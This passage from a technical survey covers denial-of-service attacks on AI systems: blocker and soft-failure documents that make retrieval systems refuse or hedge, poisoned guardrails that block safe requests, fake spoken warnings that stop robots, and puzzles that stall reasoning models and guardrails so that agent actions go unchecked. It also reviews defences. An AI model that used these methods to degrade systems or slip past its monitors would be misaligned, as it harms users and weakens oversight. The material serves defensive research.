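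FIDES could extract an account number into a variable and pass it to the payment tool without showing the planner either email. The policies in Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo tests did not check the data passed to a tool, so the payment could go through, possibly to the attacker. A stricter policy would require a trusted account number and block the payment, which is what the attacker wanted. The developer has to choose which of these risks to accept.

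The user can phone the supplier to confirm the account number and then approve that one payment, although the agent was supposed to save the user this kind of work. If the company then stores the confirmed account number in its records, the agent can check the next invoice against a trusted source, and another email about a change of bank need not delay the payment. This works only if few people can edit those records and someone keeps them up to date.

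## Documents that make retrieval systems refuse or hedge

One planted document can also make a retrieval system without trust labels less useful. The model reads the document along with the good ones and refuses to answer, or gives an answer too vague to use. Nobody seems to have tested whether distracting content blocks trust labels, but researchers have measured these refusals and vague answers on many models.

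Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024) introduced the attack as "jamming" in *Machine Against the RAG* and called the planted text a "blocker document". They suggest that a business owner might use one to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, or that an employee might use one to hide customer complaints. A refusal attracts less suspicion than a false answer because it contains nothing to fact-check and models often refuse anyway.

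The attack has to pass two stages, which Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, write as

d ∈ R(q, K′; k) and G(q, D) ∈ Y

Here K′ is the collection after the attacker has added document d, and D = R(q, K′; k) is the set of k documents that the search returns for question q. G(q, D) is the model's response to the question and those documents, and Y is the set of all refusals. For the attack to work, the search must return d, and the model must then give d more weight than the good documents returned with it.

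The first stage, getting the document retrieved, is usually easy because search software ranks documents by how closely their meaning matches the question, and the attacker can write about that question. Shafran and colleagues' blocker documents reached the top five results more than 97% of the time.

The second stage is harder because the attacker can't delete anything, so the model typically reads four good documents and one bad one. When Li and colleagues attacked GPT-5.2, the search returned documents from an older method, MutedRAG, for 94.4% of questions, but the model refused only 5.6%. With their own method, the search returned the planted documents for 82.4% of questions, and the model refused 76.3%. If the model refused only when it saw a planted document, retrieving one led to a refusal about 93% of the time with their method, compared with 6% for MutedRAG.

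A planted document also pushes a good one out of the results, which could by itself leave the user without an answer. Shafran and colleagues checked this and found that the planted document's content caused the refusals.

### The first blocker documents

The attacker in *Machine Against the RAG* can add one document, edit it repeatedly and ask the system questions, but sees only the system's answers. The attacker does not know which model or search software the system uses, but does know the exact wording of the user's question. Knowing the wording is plausible where staff fill in standard questionnaires, and less so where people write their own questions.

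Shafran and colleagues compared three kinds of blocker. The first contained an instruction to refuse, which is a prompt injection. For the second, they had GPT-4-Turbo write a passage that would leave the question unanswered. They produced the third by black-box optimisation, a trial-and-error search that changes a short text piece by piece and keeps the changes that bring the system's response closer to a refusal.

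A question counted as jammed if the system answered it before the attack but not afterwards, so the attacker got no credit for questions the system could not answer anyway. The optimised blockers jammed between 28% and 73% of questions on six open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B was among the easiest to jam, at 58% to 72%, and Mistral-7B was the hardest, at 28% to 45%. Instructions did better in some settings, reaching 90%, but they work only on models that obey text in retrieved documents.

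The passages written by GPT-4-Turbo come closest to distracting content, because they read naturally and mostly contained no instructions. They were the weakest of the three in almost every setting and never jammed more than 53% of questions. An attacker in 2024 who avoided instructions therefore had to choose between natural text that often failed and optimised text that worked better but looked like gibberish.

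Gibberish is easy to detect because its perplexity is high. The retrieved clean documents had an average perplexity of 15.93, compared with 290.64 for the optimised blockers. A randomly chosen blocker had higher perplexity than a randomly chosen clean document about 95% of the time, so a simple threshold would catch most blockers.

The optimised blockers were also fragile. When Shafran and colleagues reworded the user's question, the jamming rate fell to 16% or less. With no attacker present, rewording made the system stop answering 5% to 14% of questions, although it began answering a similar share. Giving the model ten documents instead of three cut the jamming rate from 72% to 26% for Vicuna-7B, but only from 60% to 51% for Llama-2-7B.

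A blocker optimised against one model rarely worked on another. It worked at most 19% of the time between the small open models, and at most 13% of the time on larger and commercial ones, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also optimised blockers directly against three commercial models, using ten questions for each. These blockers jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash, too few to compare the models.

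Defences against prompt injection gave mixed results. StruQ, which trains a model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, raised the success rate of optimised blockers on Llama-7B from 60% to between 70% and 80%. A stronger method, SecAlign, reduced the rate to 20% or less. Each figure comes from only 20 questions, but the results suggest that a model can learn to ignore planted instructions and still be easy to jam.

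Shafran and colleagues also argue that safety training can make jamming easier, since a model that avoids risky answers has more reasons to refuse. Of the small models they compared, Llama-2-7B ranked as the most trustworthy on one public benchmark and was the most vulnerable to jamming. But they compared only three models, so this is weak evidence on its own.

### Answers that commit to nothing

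When a system openly refuses to answer, which is called a hard failure, the user at least knows that something went wrong. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) studies soft failures, in which the model gives a fluent, relevant answer that commits to nothing useful. In one example, a user asks where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. The system answers Bass Lake, California, when there is no attack, but when a planted document is among the results, it mentions Bass Lake along with two other lakes, explains that the records conflict and recommends consulting several sources. The user will probably blame the document collection rather than an attacker.

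The planted document is distracting content, and in a system with trust labels such a hedge could also keep the answer untrusted.

In the DEJA attack, the attacker again adds one document per question and sees only the system's final answers. A second language model writes several versions of the document. DEJA scores the answer each version causes, and the second model revises the best ones for up to ten rounds. The goal is an answer that is neither useful nor an obvious refusal.

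Keyword matching would not identify such answers, because they may contain the correct fact. Zhang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 mini score each answer's utility from 1 to 5, based on whether the answer resolves the question, how specific its facts are and how much of it is new information rather than padding.

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 5.0 | accurate, concise and definite |
| 4.0–4.9 | answers the question, slightly wordy |
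| 3.6–3.9 | relevant background, but key details missing |
| 2.0–3.5 | soft failure |
| 1.0–1.9 | hard failure |

The researchers drew 100 questions each from Natural Questions (general facts), FiQA (finance) and HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts from several documents). They kept only questions on which the system scored at least 4.0 without an attack, which excluded 5 to 33 of each 100. During attacks, they let the system read one extra document so that the planted one did not displace a good one.

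The table shows the percentages of soft and hard failures under attack. The first three models are from the main experiment, and the researchers added the other three to test newer safety training.

| Model | Natural Questions, soft / hard | FiQA, soft / hard | HotpotQA, soft / hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 92.3 / 1.0 | 98.5 / 0.0 | 79.9 / 13.7 |
| Llama-2-13B | 88.2 / 1.9 | 97.8 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 14.5 |
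| Mistral-7B | 81.8 / 0.0 | 94.4 / 0.0 | 82.1 / 4.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 83.6 / 1.5 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 78.9 / 11.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 54.2 / 2.4 | 75.4 / 1.5 | 43.9 / 17.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 52.9 / 2.3 | 77.3 / 1.3 | 41.3 / 8.7 |

In the main experiment, soft failures stayed above 79% and hard failures below 15%. But Llama-2 and the Mistral version tested date from 2023, and the two Qwen models failed much less often on general facts and HotpotQA. Newer training may therefore help, but all of these models are small, so the results can't show how a current large model would behave.

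The older jamming method, adapted to aim for soft failures, caused them on 26% to 77% of questions. The comparison is not quite like for like, because those rates appear to cover all 100 questions, including those the system could not answer even without an attack.

GPT-4.1 mini scored the answers both during DEJA's optimisation of the documents and in the final evaluation, so the documents could have exploited quirks in its scoring. Other judges gave similar but mostly lower figures. On one set of general questions, the soft-failure rate was 90.9% when GPT-4.1 mini judged the answers and 80.8% when the larger GPT-4.1 did. Four graduate students also rated 50 answers from each dataset without knowing which documents came from an attacker, and the soft-failure rates from their ratings were within 3 points of the automatic ones. The effect is probably real, but the exact rate depends on the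 judge.

### Filters, fact-checks and commercial models

Because a language model writes the planted documents, they no longer look like gibberish. Zhang and colleagues measured how well perplexity, or how unpredictable a text is to a language model, separated them from clean documents. A score of 1 means that every planted document has higher perplexity than every clean one, and 0.5 is chance. Perplexity scored 0.548 for general facts and 0.760 for HotpotQA. It scored 0.197 on the financial data, which means that the planted documents were usually more predictable than the clean ones. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would tend to delete clean financial documents and keep planted ones.

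Rewording the question reduced soft failures only slightly, from 96.7% to 91.3% for general facts and from 85.1% to 83.9% for HotpotQA. The attacker's documents address the question's subject rather than its wording, so the search usually still returned them. Giving the model more documents did not weaken the attack. For Mistral-7B, the soft-failure rate rose from 85.6% with four documents to 92.2% with ten.

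Checks on the content of the answer worked better, but a drop in soft failures could overstate their benefit. Self-RAG, which uses a model trained to criticise its own output, reduced soft failures on FiQA from 95.2% to 68.1%, but hard failures rose from zero to 24.2%. The user therefore still failed to get a useful answer for 92.3% of questions. On HotpotQA, total failures fell only from 86.2% to 84.7%. Chain-of-Verification, which adds a fact-checking step, helped more, reducing total failures for general facts from 90.9% to 62.7%.

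Checking the answer's citations barely helped. Soft failures for general facts fell from 90.9% to 85.5%. The planted document contains the claim that the records conflict, so an answer that repeats this claim cites it accurately.

The documents also worked on models for which DEJA had not optimised them. Those optimised against Llama-2-7B caused soft failures for 67.0% of questions on GPT-4.1 mini, 71.4% on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 47.3% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three are small, inexpensive models that their developers have since replaced. These rates are far higher than the 13% that the early blockers achieved on commercial models, although the two studies tested different models and counted different failures.

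### Using refusal habits that models share

Li and colleagues provide better evidence about recent models. They tested nine models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 200 questions from each of three datasets. Their attack, TabooRAG, tries to make the model that writes the answer refuse by exploiting its safety training.

Companies train their models to refuse requests that could cause physical harm, express social bias or break the law. A planted document can therefore describe circumstances in which answering an ordinary question would seem harmful or illegal. The model may then refuse because of its training, even though the document contains no instruction to refuse. The categories of refused requests overlap a great deal between companies, which the researchers call "alignment homogeneity", so a document that makes one model refuse may also work on others.

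An attacker who relies on habits that models share doesn't need to contact the target before the attack. TabooRAG tests each document on a separate system that the attacker controls, then plants it once. It needed an average of 9 model calls per question, compared with 3,913 for the optimised blocker documents of Shafran and colleagues, whose method sent most of its calls to the system under attack. An operator who watches for thousands of nearly identical queries might catch the older attack but would see no such queries from TabooRAG.

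The table gives the percentage of questions that GPT-5.2 refused or failed to answer under several attacks. MutedRAG plants an explicit dangerous request to trigger a refusal, and WDoS plants a warning with an instruction to refuse. This percentage is the attack success rate, so it measures the loss of availability directly, unlike the success rate in hijacking tests.

| Attack | Natural Questions | MS-MARCO (web questions) | HotpotQA |
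|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised blocker | 21.5 | 19.5 | 25.2 |
| MutedRAG | 5.6 | 2.0 | 4.6 |
| WDoS | 25.0 | 8.5 | 87.7 |
| TabooRAG | 76.3 | 68.5 | 94.5 |

MutedRAG had jammed 74.8% of the general questions on Llama-3-8B, so newer models resist the cruder attacks. WDoS remained strong on HotpotQA, but a filter that screened new documents for injected instructions reduced its success rate there to zero. With that filter, TabooRAG had the highest success rate in all 27 combinations of model and dataset. It averaged 62.1%, compared with 37.1% for the best alternative in each combination.

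GPT-5.2 was one of the models tested in this experiment, and it also wrote the planted documents and judged which responses were refusals. A model might be more easily influenced by text it wrote itself. But GPT-5.2 still refused between 41.7% and 65.7% of the general questions when Li and colleagues had five weaker models write the documents, so this effect can explain at most part of the result.

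Documents that the researchers tested on one model also made another model refuse, which is evidence that different models tend to refuse in response to similar content. Documents tested only on Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024, caused GPT-5.2 to refuse 83.3% of the general questions. Those tested on Gemma-3-12B caused it to refuse 61.1%. The choice of practice model therefore affects the refusal rate, but the attacker does not need access to a model similar to the target.

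Improving the search step sometimes helped the attacker. Adding a second ranking step based on a Qwen model increased the share of planted documents that reached GPT-5.2 from 82.4% to 98.1%, and refusals rose from 76.3% to 89.8%. A different ranking model left both figures almost unchanged. TabooRAG also remained effective when the researchers gave the model every document known to contain the answer.

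Li and colleagues tried several defences on GPT-5.2. Rewording the question reduced refusals on MS-MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8% but had almost no effect on the other two datasets. A fake-news detector reduced refusals from 76.3% to 53.7% for general facts but had almost no effect on MS-MARCO. A second check on whether each refusal was justified reduced the rates by less than 3 percentage points, because it relied on the same document, which contained the same plausible reason to refuse. Some filters slightly raised the refusal rate, probably by removing good documents and leaving the planted one.

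With these defences, the model reads the planted document together with the good ones, unless a filter removes it first. If the model read each document separately, the planted one could spoil only one of several answers.

### Answering from each document separately

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, built a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default one passage per group. The model answers the question from each group separately and says "I don't know" if the group has no relevant information. RobustRAG then combines the answers.

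For multiple-choice questions it can simply count votes. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG therefore extracts keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps a keyword if the count is at least

μ = min(αn, β)

where n is the number of answers other than "I don't know", and α and β are settings, by default 0.2 and 3 for short answers. Finally, the model answers the question again using only the surviving keywords, without seeing any of the passages.

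Suppose a search for New York's population returns ten pages. Six give 8.4 million, the attacker's page gives 7.6 million, and three contain nothing relevant. There are seven answers, so the threshold μ is min(0.2 × 7, 3) = 1.4. The keyword "8.4 million" has a count of six and is kept, while "7.6 million" has a count of one and is dropped.

If the attacker's page instead makes the model say "I don't know", the software ignores that answer and the attack fails. A refusal worded differently, for example one on safety grounds, would count as an answer, but its words would usually appear only once and so be discarded too. A hedge that mentions the right figure among several false ones might add a vote for the right one. This defence should therefore work well against blockers and soft failures, though neither Li and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues tested it.

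### What the guarantee covers

RobustRAG has a mathematical guarantee for some questions. Let k be the number of passages the system reads and k′ the number the attacker can plant. The planted passages can push out at most the k′ lowest-ranked good ones, so at least k − k′ good passages remain. In a vote, each planted passage can add one vote to the runner-up. If the winner leads by more than k′ votes among the remaining good passages, the attacker can't change the result, whatever the planted text contains.

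For keywords, suppose nine good pages and one planted page all give an answer. The threshold is then 2, meaning that a keyword survives only if at least two pages use it. Keywords used by two or more good pages always survive, and those that no good page uses are always dropped. The attacker can affect only the keywords that exactly one good page uses, by repeating them to raise their count to 2. To evaluate the defence, the researchers tried every combination of those keywords, generated the final answer for each and recorded the worst score. If the worst answer is correct, no planted page can prevent a correct answer.

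To generate longer texts, RobustRAG adds up the next-token probabilities that the model assigns when it reads each passage separately. One planted passage can change any token's total by at most 1, which again limits the damage. If the totals of the two leading tokens are too close, RobustRAG can use the token that the model would choose without any passages.

Xiang and colleagues tested 100 questions per question-answering dataset, with ten passages and one attacker. On questions about recent news with no attack, Mistral-7B answered 71% correctly with the keyword-counting defence and 69% without it. The defended model was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly whatever the attacker planted. On general facts, the guaranteed share was between 26% and 36%, depending on the model and method. These guarantees cover the worst case, and real attacks did less damage. A prompt injection reduced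 undefended Mistral-7B to 5% on the news questions, while the defended system still answered 72% correctly. The attacks tested were meant to produce specific wrong answers rather than refusals.

The guarantee still covers refusals, because an answer counts as correct only if it contains the reference answer. Few defences offer a comparable guarantee of availability. This one is weaker for soft failures, because the vague reply that listed Bass Lake among three lakes would also have counted as correct.

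The defence needs several good pages that contain the answer. With the default settings and one planted page that gives a false figure, at least five other pages must give an answer before the threshold rises above 1 and removes a keyword found only on the planted page. If only one page has the right answer, the right and wrong figures both get through, and the final model has to choose between them or hedge. An attacker can therefore still deny answers about obscure subjects, such as a small company's opening hours. Xiang and colleagues note that when malicious passages outnumber useful ones, even a person could not reliably answer from the passages alone.

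Questions that combine facts from several pages are also a problem, because no single page contains enough to answer them. The researchers leave these for future work and suggest breaking each one into simpler questions. TabooRAG achieved its highest rate against GPT-5.2 on HotpotQA, which consists of such questions. Larger groups let the model combine more passages, but one planted passage then spoils a larger share of the answers. The defence also took between 1.16 and 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval.

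### When sources disagree

One bad page will often contradict several good ones, so the designer has to decide how the system handles conflicting sources. To prevent false answers, the designer may have it decline to answer whenever its sources conflict. An attacker can then deny service with a single page that contradicts the others.

Requiring a clear majority is a compromise. Suppose four good pages support the right answer, each page has one vote, and planted pages do not displace good ones. The system answers only if one answer leads by at least m votes.

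| Required lead m | Planted pages needed to cause a refusal | Planted pages needed to force a false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 |
| 4 | 1 | 8 |

Each vote added to the required lead means the attacker needs one more page to force a false answer and one fewer to force a refusal. RobustRAG returns the leading answer however small the lead. It lets the model abstain on a single page, but that only removes the page from the count. The attacker benefits when the system abstains from answering the whole question.

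Researchers who report only how often attackers force a false answer will favour the strict rules at the bottom of the table. *PRA-RAG* (2026), a later defence that also combines passages and limits how far planted text can shift the meaning of the result, addresses this by requiring accuracy under attack to stay at or above a level θ that the user chooses. Its goal is the lowest attack success rate that meets this requirement. A system that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero but fail the requirement. Because θ applies to average accuracy, an attacker could still deny users answers to a few chosen questions.

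Refusing is sometimes the right choice. If two equally credible pages give different doses for a medicine, a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer. But if a user asks for New York's population, the system could answer 8.4 million and mention that one unfamiliar site gives 7.6 million, which is more useful than refusing. To do this well, the system needs a measure of how reliable each source is, because counting pages gives an official statistic and an anonymous post equal weight.

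## Safety checks that halt or stall the system

Many systems have a guardrail, a separate check that allows or blocks an input, an output or an action. Developers add guardrails to stop harmful requests and hijacked agents, and the system has to wait for the guardrail's decision before it continues. An attacker can plant content that causes a false alarm, so that the guardrail blocks something harmless, or content that takes so long to analyse that the system stalls. The documents that made retrieval systems refuse ordinary questions also caused false alarms, but in the model that writes the answers rather than in a guardrail.

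### Guardrails that block safe requests

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard Is a Double-Edged Sword*, looked for ways to make a guardrail block safe requests, whereas most guardrail tests check whether harmful requests get through. They first released the study in 2024, and its figures are for models that developers have since replaced.

In their notation, the guardrail is a function f that returns 1 if it judges a request unsafe and 0 if not. A request consists of the user's text m_u and a template m_t that the user's software adds. The attacker changes the template to g(m_t), so that for every safe text

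f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0 but f(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1

where ⊕ joins two texts. If the attack works perfectly, the user can't get an answer to anything.

The researchers considered four attackers. The first knows the guardrail's parameters and uses them to find a short text that makes the guardrail reject any request containing it. The second has to find such a text by trial and error. The third can't change the template but plants examples in the training data that teach the model to refuse safe requests. The fourth can both change the template and plant examples, and trains the model to refuse only when the request contains an innocent-looking trigger sentence.

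| Attacker | Model | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| knows the parameters | Llama Guard 3 | 98.8% |
| trial and error | Llama Guard 3 | 85.1% |
| trial and error | GPT-3.5 | 52.7% |
| trial and error | GPT-4o | 15.5% |
| poisons the training data | GPT-3.5 | 57.4% |
| poisons the training data | GPT-4o | 2.3% |
| poisons the data and adds a trigger | GPT-3.5 | 77.8% |
| poisons the data and adds a trigger | GPT-4o | 12.5% |

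In the first four rows, the added text comes at the end of the request, and in the first row it averages only 40 characters. Newer versions of Llama Guard, a family of open guardrail models, were easier to attack. Text inserted at a random point made the original version block 53.5% of safe requests and the third version 83.5%.

Attack texts that worked on Llama Guard 3 made GPT-4o refuse only 0.7% of requests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reasoning protects GPT-4o, but this is doubtful because GPT-4o, unlike later models, does not write out long reasoning before it answers.

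These attackers have to alter the user's software or the model's training data, which requires more access than publishing a web page. Anyone with that much access could break the software instead, although the researchers argue that a crash would be easier to notice. The added texts were mostly fragments left over from a harmful request, so they resemble the gibberish blocker documents of 2024 more than they resemble distracting content.

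The researchers tested two defences: randomly altering the request, and adding text optimised to counteract the attack. Both reduced the share of safe requests that the attack blocked. But the guardrail then caught fewer than 30% of unsafe requests, and it blocked more than 10% of safe ones even without an attack.

### Robots that stop for false warnings

An attacker may need only a loudspeaker to target a system that listens to its surroundings. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-Controlled Robots* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) simulates a household robot controlled by a language model. At each decision, the model receives a picture of the room, the user's task, the conversation so far and a transcript of the microphone audio, then chooses one of 25 actions, such as moving, stopping or alerting a person. The robot has no separate guardrail, so the same model must also decide whether a warning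 is genuine.

The attacker adds a safety-sounding phrase of one to five tokens to the transcript. Some of the 15 phrases order the robot to stop, and others only report a hazard. The researchers tested four models with seven system prompts. One prompt, the undefended baseline, treats audio as trustworthy, and the other six are defences.

With the baseline prompt, the five most effective phrases stopped the robot in 45% to 84% of trials, depending on the model. With no injected phrase, undefended models stopped less than 0.5% of the time. Orders worked better than reports, succeeding 7.8% to 33.9% of the time across all models and prompts, compared with 1.7% to 10.9% for reports. The most effective report described a fault inside a motor, which the camera can't show. Reports of visible hazards, such as a spill, rarely worked. Only the reports count as distracting content, because they contain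 no instruction.

Steinberg and Gal also measured the Disruption Success Rate, the share of trials in which the model chooses any disruptive action that doesn't advance the task. These actions include stops, false alerts to a person, and acknowledgements, in which the robot replies to the warning instead of working. Each cell below gives the percentage of trials with a stop, then the percentage with any disruption, for the five most effective phrases.

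| System prompt | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust audio (baseline) | 71.0 / 77.0 | 70.4 / 70.4 | 45.0 / 45.0 | 84.0 / 96.0 |
| Distrust all audio | 5.0 / 5.0 | 1.7 / 26.7 | 30.0 / 34.0 | 10.0 / 98.0 |
| Obey only registered voices | 39.0 / 44.0 | 41.2 / 75.0 | 57.0 / 59.0 | 94.0 / 100.0 |
| Wait for three warnings in five seconds | 0.0 / 39.0 | 0.4 / 5.4 | 30.0 / 32.0 | 6.0 / 87.0 |
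| Check the warning against the picture | 13.0 / 31.0 | 10.4 / 10.8 | 71.0 / 71.0 | 28.0 / 86.0 |
| Be cautious but don't stop | 12.0 / 53.0 | 7.9 / 25.0 | 32.0 / 34.0 | 45.0 / 100.0 |
| Reason through four steps first | 12.0 / 21.0 | 14.2 / 14.2 | 34.0 / 34.0 | 28.0 / 100.0 |

Telling Qwen to distrust audio cut its stops from 84% to 10%, but the model then acknowledged the phrase in 88% of trials. It replied that it had heard the alert and would not act on it, which used up a turn in which the robot could have worked. An attacker could repeat the attack to keep the robot acknowledging alerts, and an operator who watches only for stops would miss it.

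Some of those acknowledgements would have happened without the attack. The researchers calculate that the attack added 31.5 percentage points to Qwen's disruption rate under this prompt, which implies a rate of about two thirds with no attack. They report lower no-attack rates for Qwen elsewhere, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

They conclude that defences change the form of the disruption without removing it. This conclusion fits Qwen better than the other models. Gemini's disruption rate fell from 77% to 5% when it was prompted to distrust audio, and GPT-5 Nano's fell from 70.4% to 5.4% when it had to wait for three warnings. In four-turn conversations, however, Gemini's rate was still 30.7% even when it was prompted to distrust audio.

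A robot that ignores false warnings may also ignore real ones. When told to distrust audio, all four models responded to fewer than 7% of genuine hazards. A robot that waits for three warnings would presumably ignore a person who shouts only once.

Two different warnings usually stopped the models more often than the same warning repeated. Different warnings stopped GPT-5 Nano in 96.7% of trials, compared with 69.4% for a repeated warning, and Qwen in 90.0%, compared with 45.8%. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, even though both come from the same loudspeaker. They put the advantage at two to eight times, but it was at most about twofold when both warnings were drawn from the six strongest phrases.

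Safety training may not cause these stops. The researchers tested a version of Qwen with its tendency to refuse harmful requests removed, and it stopped about as often as the original (in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8%). But heeding a warning is different from refusing a harmful request, so the result doesn't rule out every effect of training.

The researchers recommend defenses outside the prompt, such as verifying the speaker's voice before transcription or using a separate hazard detector. They tested neither, and the study used no physical robot. A trust label on the transcript would not distinguish real warnings from fake ones, because a passer-by who shouts a real warning is as untrusted as the attacker's loudspeaker.

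### Slowing a model without changing its answer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and an attacker can make it write far more of them than it needs. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that plants a laborious puzzle in a web page or document, along with text that gets the model to solve it. The model works through the puzzle in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question, usually as well as it would have without the puzzle. Because the planted text contains instructions, the attack is a prompt injection, here aimed at the system's availability.

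Puzzles distract the model most when they have many small steps it can verify, because it keeps going back to check them. Sudokus took an average of about 21,000 reasoning tokens across three models, while problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad took about 8,900.

The largest increase was 46-fold, for OpenAI's o1 on questions about short passages. Its reasoning grew from about 160 tokens to 7,440. On questions with longer documents, it grew 13-fold, from about 570 tokens to 7,150. The attack added roughly 7,000 tokens in both cases, so the multiple was higher for short passages mostly because the model normally reasoned so little about them.

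The researchers tested nine models. GPT-5 used 20 times as many reasoning tokens on the short passages, where its accuracy fell by one percentage point, and 6 times as many on the longer documents, where it fell by four. Claude 3.7's accuracy fell further, from 80% to 66% on a set of murder mysteries. In a single trial on the live ChatGPT website, a planted document increased the time to a correct answer from 11 seconds to 93.

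Chatbot users wait longer, and the company that runs the chatbot pays for the extra tokens. If the developer has capped the output length, the model may reach the cap before it starts the answer, so the user gets no answer.

Three commercial or open guardrails failed to flag the planted text. With o1 set to a lower reasoning effort, its reasoning still grew from 345 tokens to 4,940. In a small test, rewording the retrieved text removed the slowdown from a general-purpose version of the attack but reduced accuracy from 60% to 50%. Kumar and colleagues propose setting the reasoning budget from the user's question alone, which the attacker can't edit, but they did not test this.

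### Why a guardrail ignores a puzzle

The same puzzles barely slow a guardrail. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, studied guardrails that are themselves language models. Before each action, such a guardrail reads the user's task, the agent's history and the proposed action. It writes an analysis and ends with a verdict to allow or block. The researchers measure an attack by the ratio

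|Φ(c[p])| / |Φ(c)|

where c is the material that the guardrail reads, c[p] is the same material with the planted text p, and |Φ| is the length of the analysis.

Six earlier methods of slowing a model, including OverThink, were tested on a guardrail based on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The guardrail's analysis became only 1.11 to 1.20 times as long, which is within the normal variation. The comparison covered only one model, but the proposed explanation is plausible. The guardrail's instructions confine it to judging whether an action is safe, so it has reason to inspect a Sudoku on a web page but not to solve it.

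Text that resembles a guardrail's own task can make the guardrail's analysis much longer. Guardrails usually list the possible risks, assess each one, weigh the evidence and give a verdict. If a web page contains what looks like a longer version of this procedure, the model tends to adopt it and work through every part. Such text made the Claude 3.5 Haiku guardrail's analysis 27.7 times as long.

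Measurements inside a guardrail model support this account. During these long analyses, the model's attention to section headings, including those it had just written, was 9.6 times its usual level. Its average uncertainty about the next token fell from 0.264 bits to 0.132. The model seems to have been following a template, with each completed section making another more likely.

Zhou and colleagues developed the planted texts on one small open guardrail and then tried them on others. Across eight models, the analyses became 13 to 63 times as long. The abstract gives this range in tokens, but the underlying table is in characters. The eight include the model used to develop the texts, so only seven show that the attack transfers. A filter for prompt injection missed the texts because they read like an ordinary safety analysis.

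The largest slowdown, 148 times, occurred in a single check that took more than 12 minutes in a system of several agents. On average, text planted in the agents' messages made checks 8 times slower, and text in tool results made them about 10 times slower. Agents that had read nothing harmful but shared the guardrail waited between 113 and 146 seconds for it to finish with the affected agent, and the system completed 23.3% less work in the same time.

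Some agents have no separate guardrail and rate the risk of their own actions. In one such coding agent, the model concentrated on the programming task, so the researchers planted contradictory information about the risks instead of a longer procedure. When they put this information in a project's documentation, the agent used 25.9 times as many reasoning tokens on average. This version of the attack is the closest to distracting content because it relies largely on plausible claims that are hard to reconcile. The file also stays in the project, where it can slow down other developers' agents.

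A guardrail that produces short outputs is harder to slow down. ShieldAgent, trained to give a brief analysis and a verdict, normally stopped after about 170 tokens per check. The researchers made its output 18 times longer only by forcing it to continue past its usual stopping point, which planted text alone would not do.

They also argue that more capable guardrails are more vulnerable because they follow the planted procedure more faithfully. Their test with web agents suggests the opposite, since the same text slowed GPT-4o mini by a factor of 27.6 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 by a factor of 6.89. But a model that already reasons at length takes longer to begin with, so the same added delay produces a smaller ratio. These ratios therefore don't show which guardrail would keep a user waiting longer.

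### When the time runs out

The obvious remedy is to limit the guardrail's time or tokens. The developer then has to decide whether the system allows the action (fails open) or blocks it (fails closed) when the guardrail reaches the limit without a verdict.

Zhou and colleagues tested both policies on a web agent with ten shopping tasks. With no attack, the agent completed five tasks and each check took 1.28 seconds. Under attack and with no time limit, it completed four, and the average check took 35 seconds. The researchers then set a limit of 30 seconds. When the system failed open, the agent completed six tasks, one more than without an attack, because the guardrail no longer had time to block harmless actions by mistake. But in one task the agent filled in the payment details and placed the order while 10 of its 11 checks timed out. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of 55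 actions and the agent completed three tasks.

With only ten tasks, a difference of one or two could be chance. The number of unchecked or blocked actions is better evidence, and simple arithmetic shows how quickly such actions add up. Suppose a task needs 15 actions, and each check has a 10% chance of running out of time, independently of the others. The chance that all 15 finish is

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

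so about 79% of tasks include at least one timeout. If the system fails open, the agent takes at least one unchecked action in those tasks. If it fails closed and never retries, the same 79% of tasks stop before the end.

A developer can choose different policies for different actions. The system could fail open when the agent tries to scroll down a page and fail closed when it tries to make a payment. This limits the damage, although an attacker who wants to prevent payments still succeeds.

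Defences based on trust labels fail closed, because an answer that fails the influence test stays untrusted. The label check is hard to stall because it only compares labels, which takes the same time whatever the text says. An attacker can still delay the system by making the model take longer to write its answer.

### Using refusals against attacking agents

A refusal helps the defender when the refusing agent belongs to an attacker. Tracebit, a security company, sells decoys that raise an alert when an intruder touches them. Cox (2026) reports in *Context bombs* that, in an earlier study of ten models, such decoys reliably detected attacks by AI agents. Detecting an attack does not stop it, so Tracebit looked for decoys that would.

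Tracebit's working paper *Context Bombs* (July 2026) describes how a defender can stop an attacking agent by hiding a short text in a decoy for it to read. The text, called a context bomb, is on a subject that the model's safety training or its provider's filters will not allow. The researchers mostly avoided texts about hacking, because an agent that reaches the decoy has already shown that it will hack.

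The researchers tested five models in a cloud account with about 300 resources and ten possible attack routes. Each agent began with a low-level login and instructions to do as much as it could without destroying anything. Some runs used a clean account, and others used an account that was identical except for one decoy password entry containing a context bomb. The researchers scored 152 runs.

| Result | Clean account | With a context bomb |
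|---|---|---|
| Agent gained full administrator access | 57% | 5% |
| Agent also planted a lasting way back in | 36% | 1% |
| Agent completed at least one route of attack | 91% | 15% |
| Average number of routes completed | 1.53 | 0.16 |

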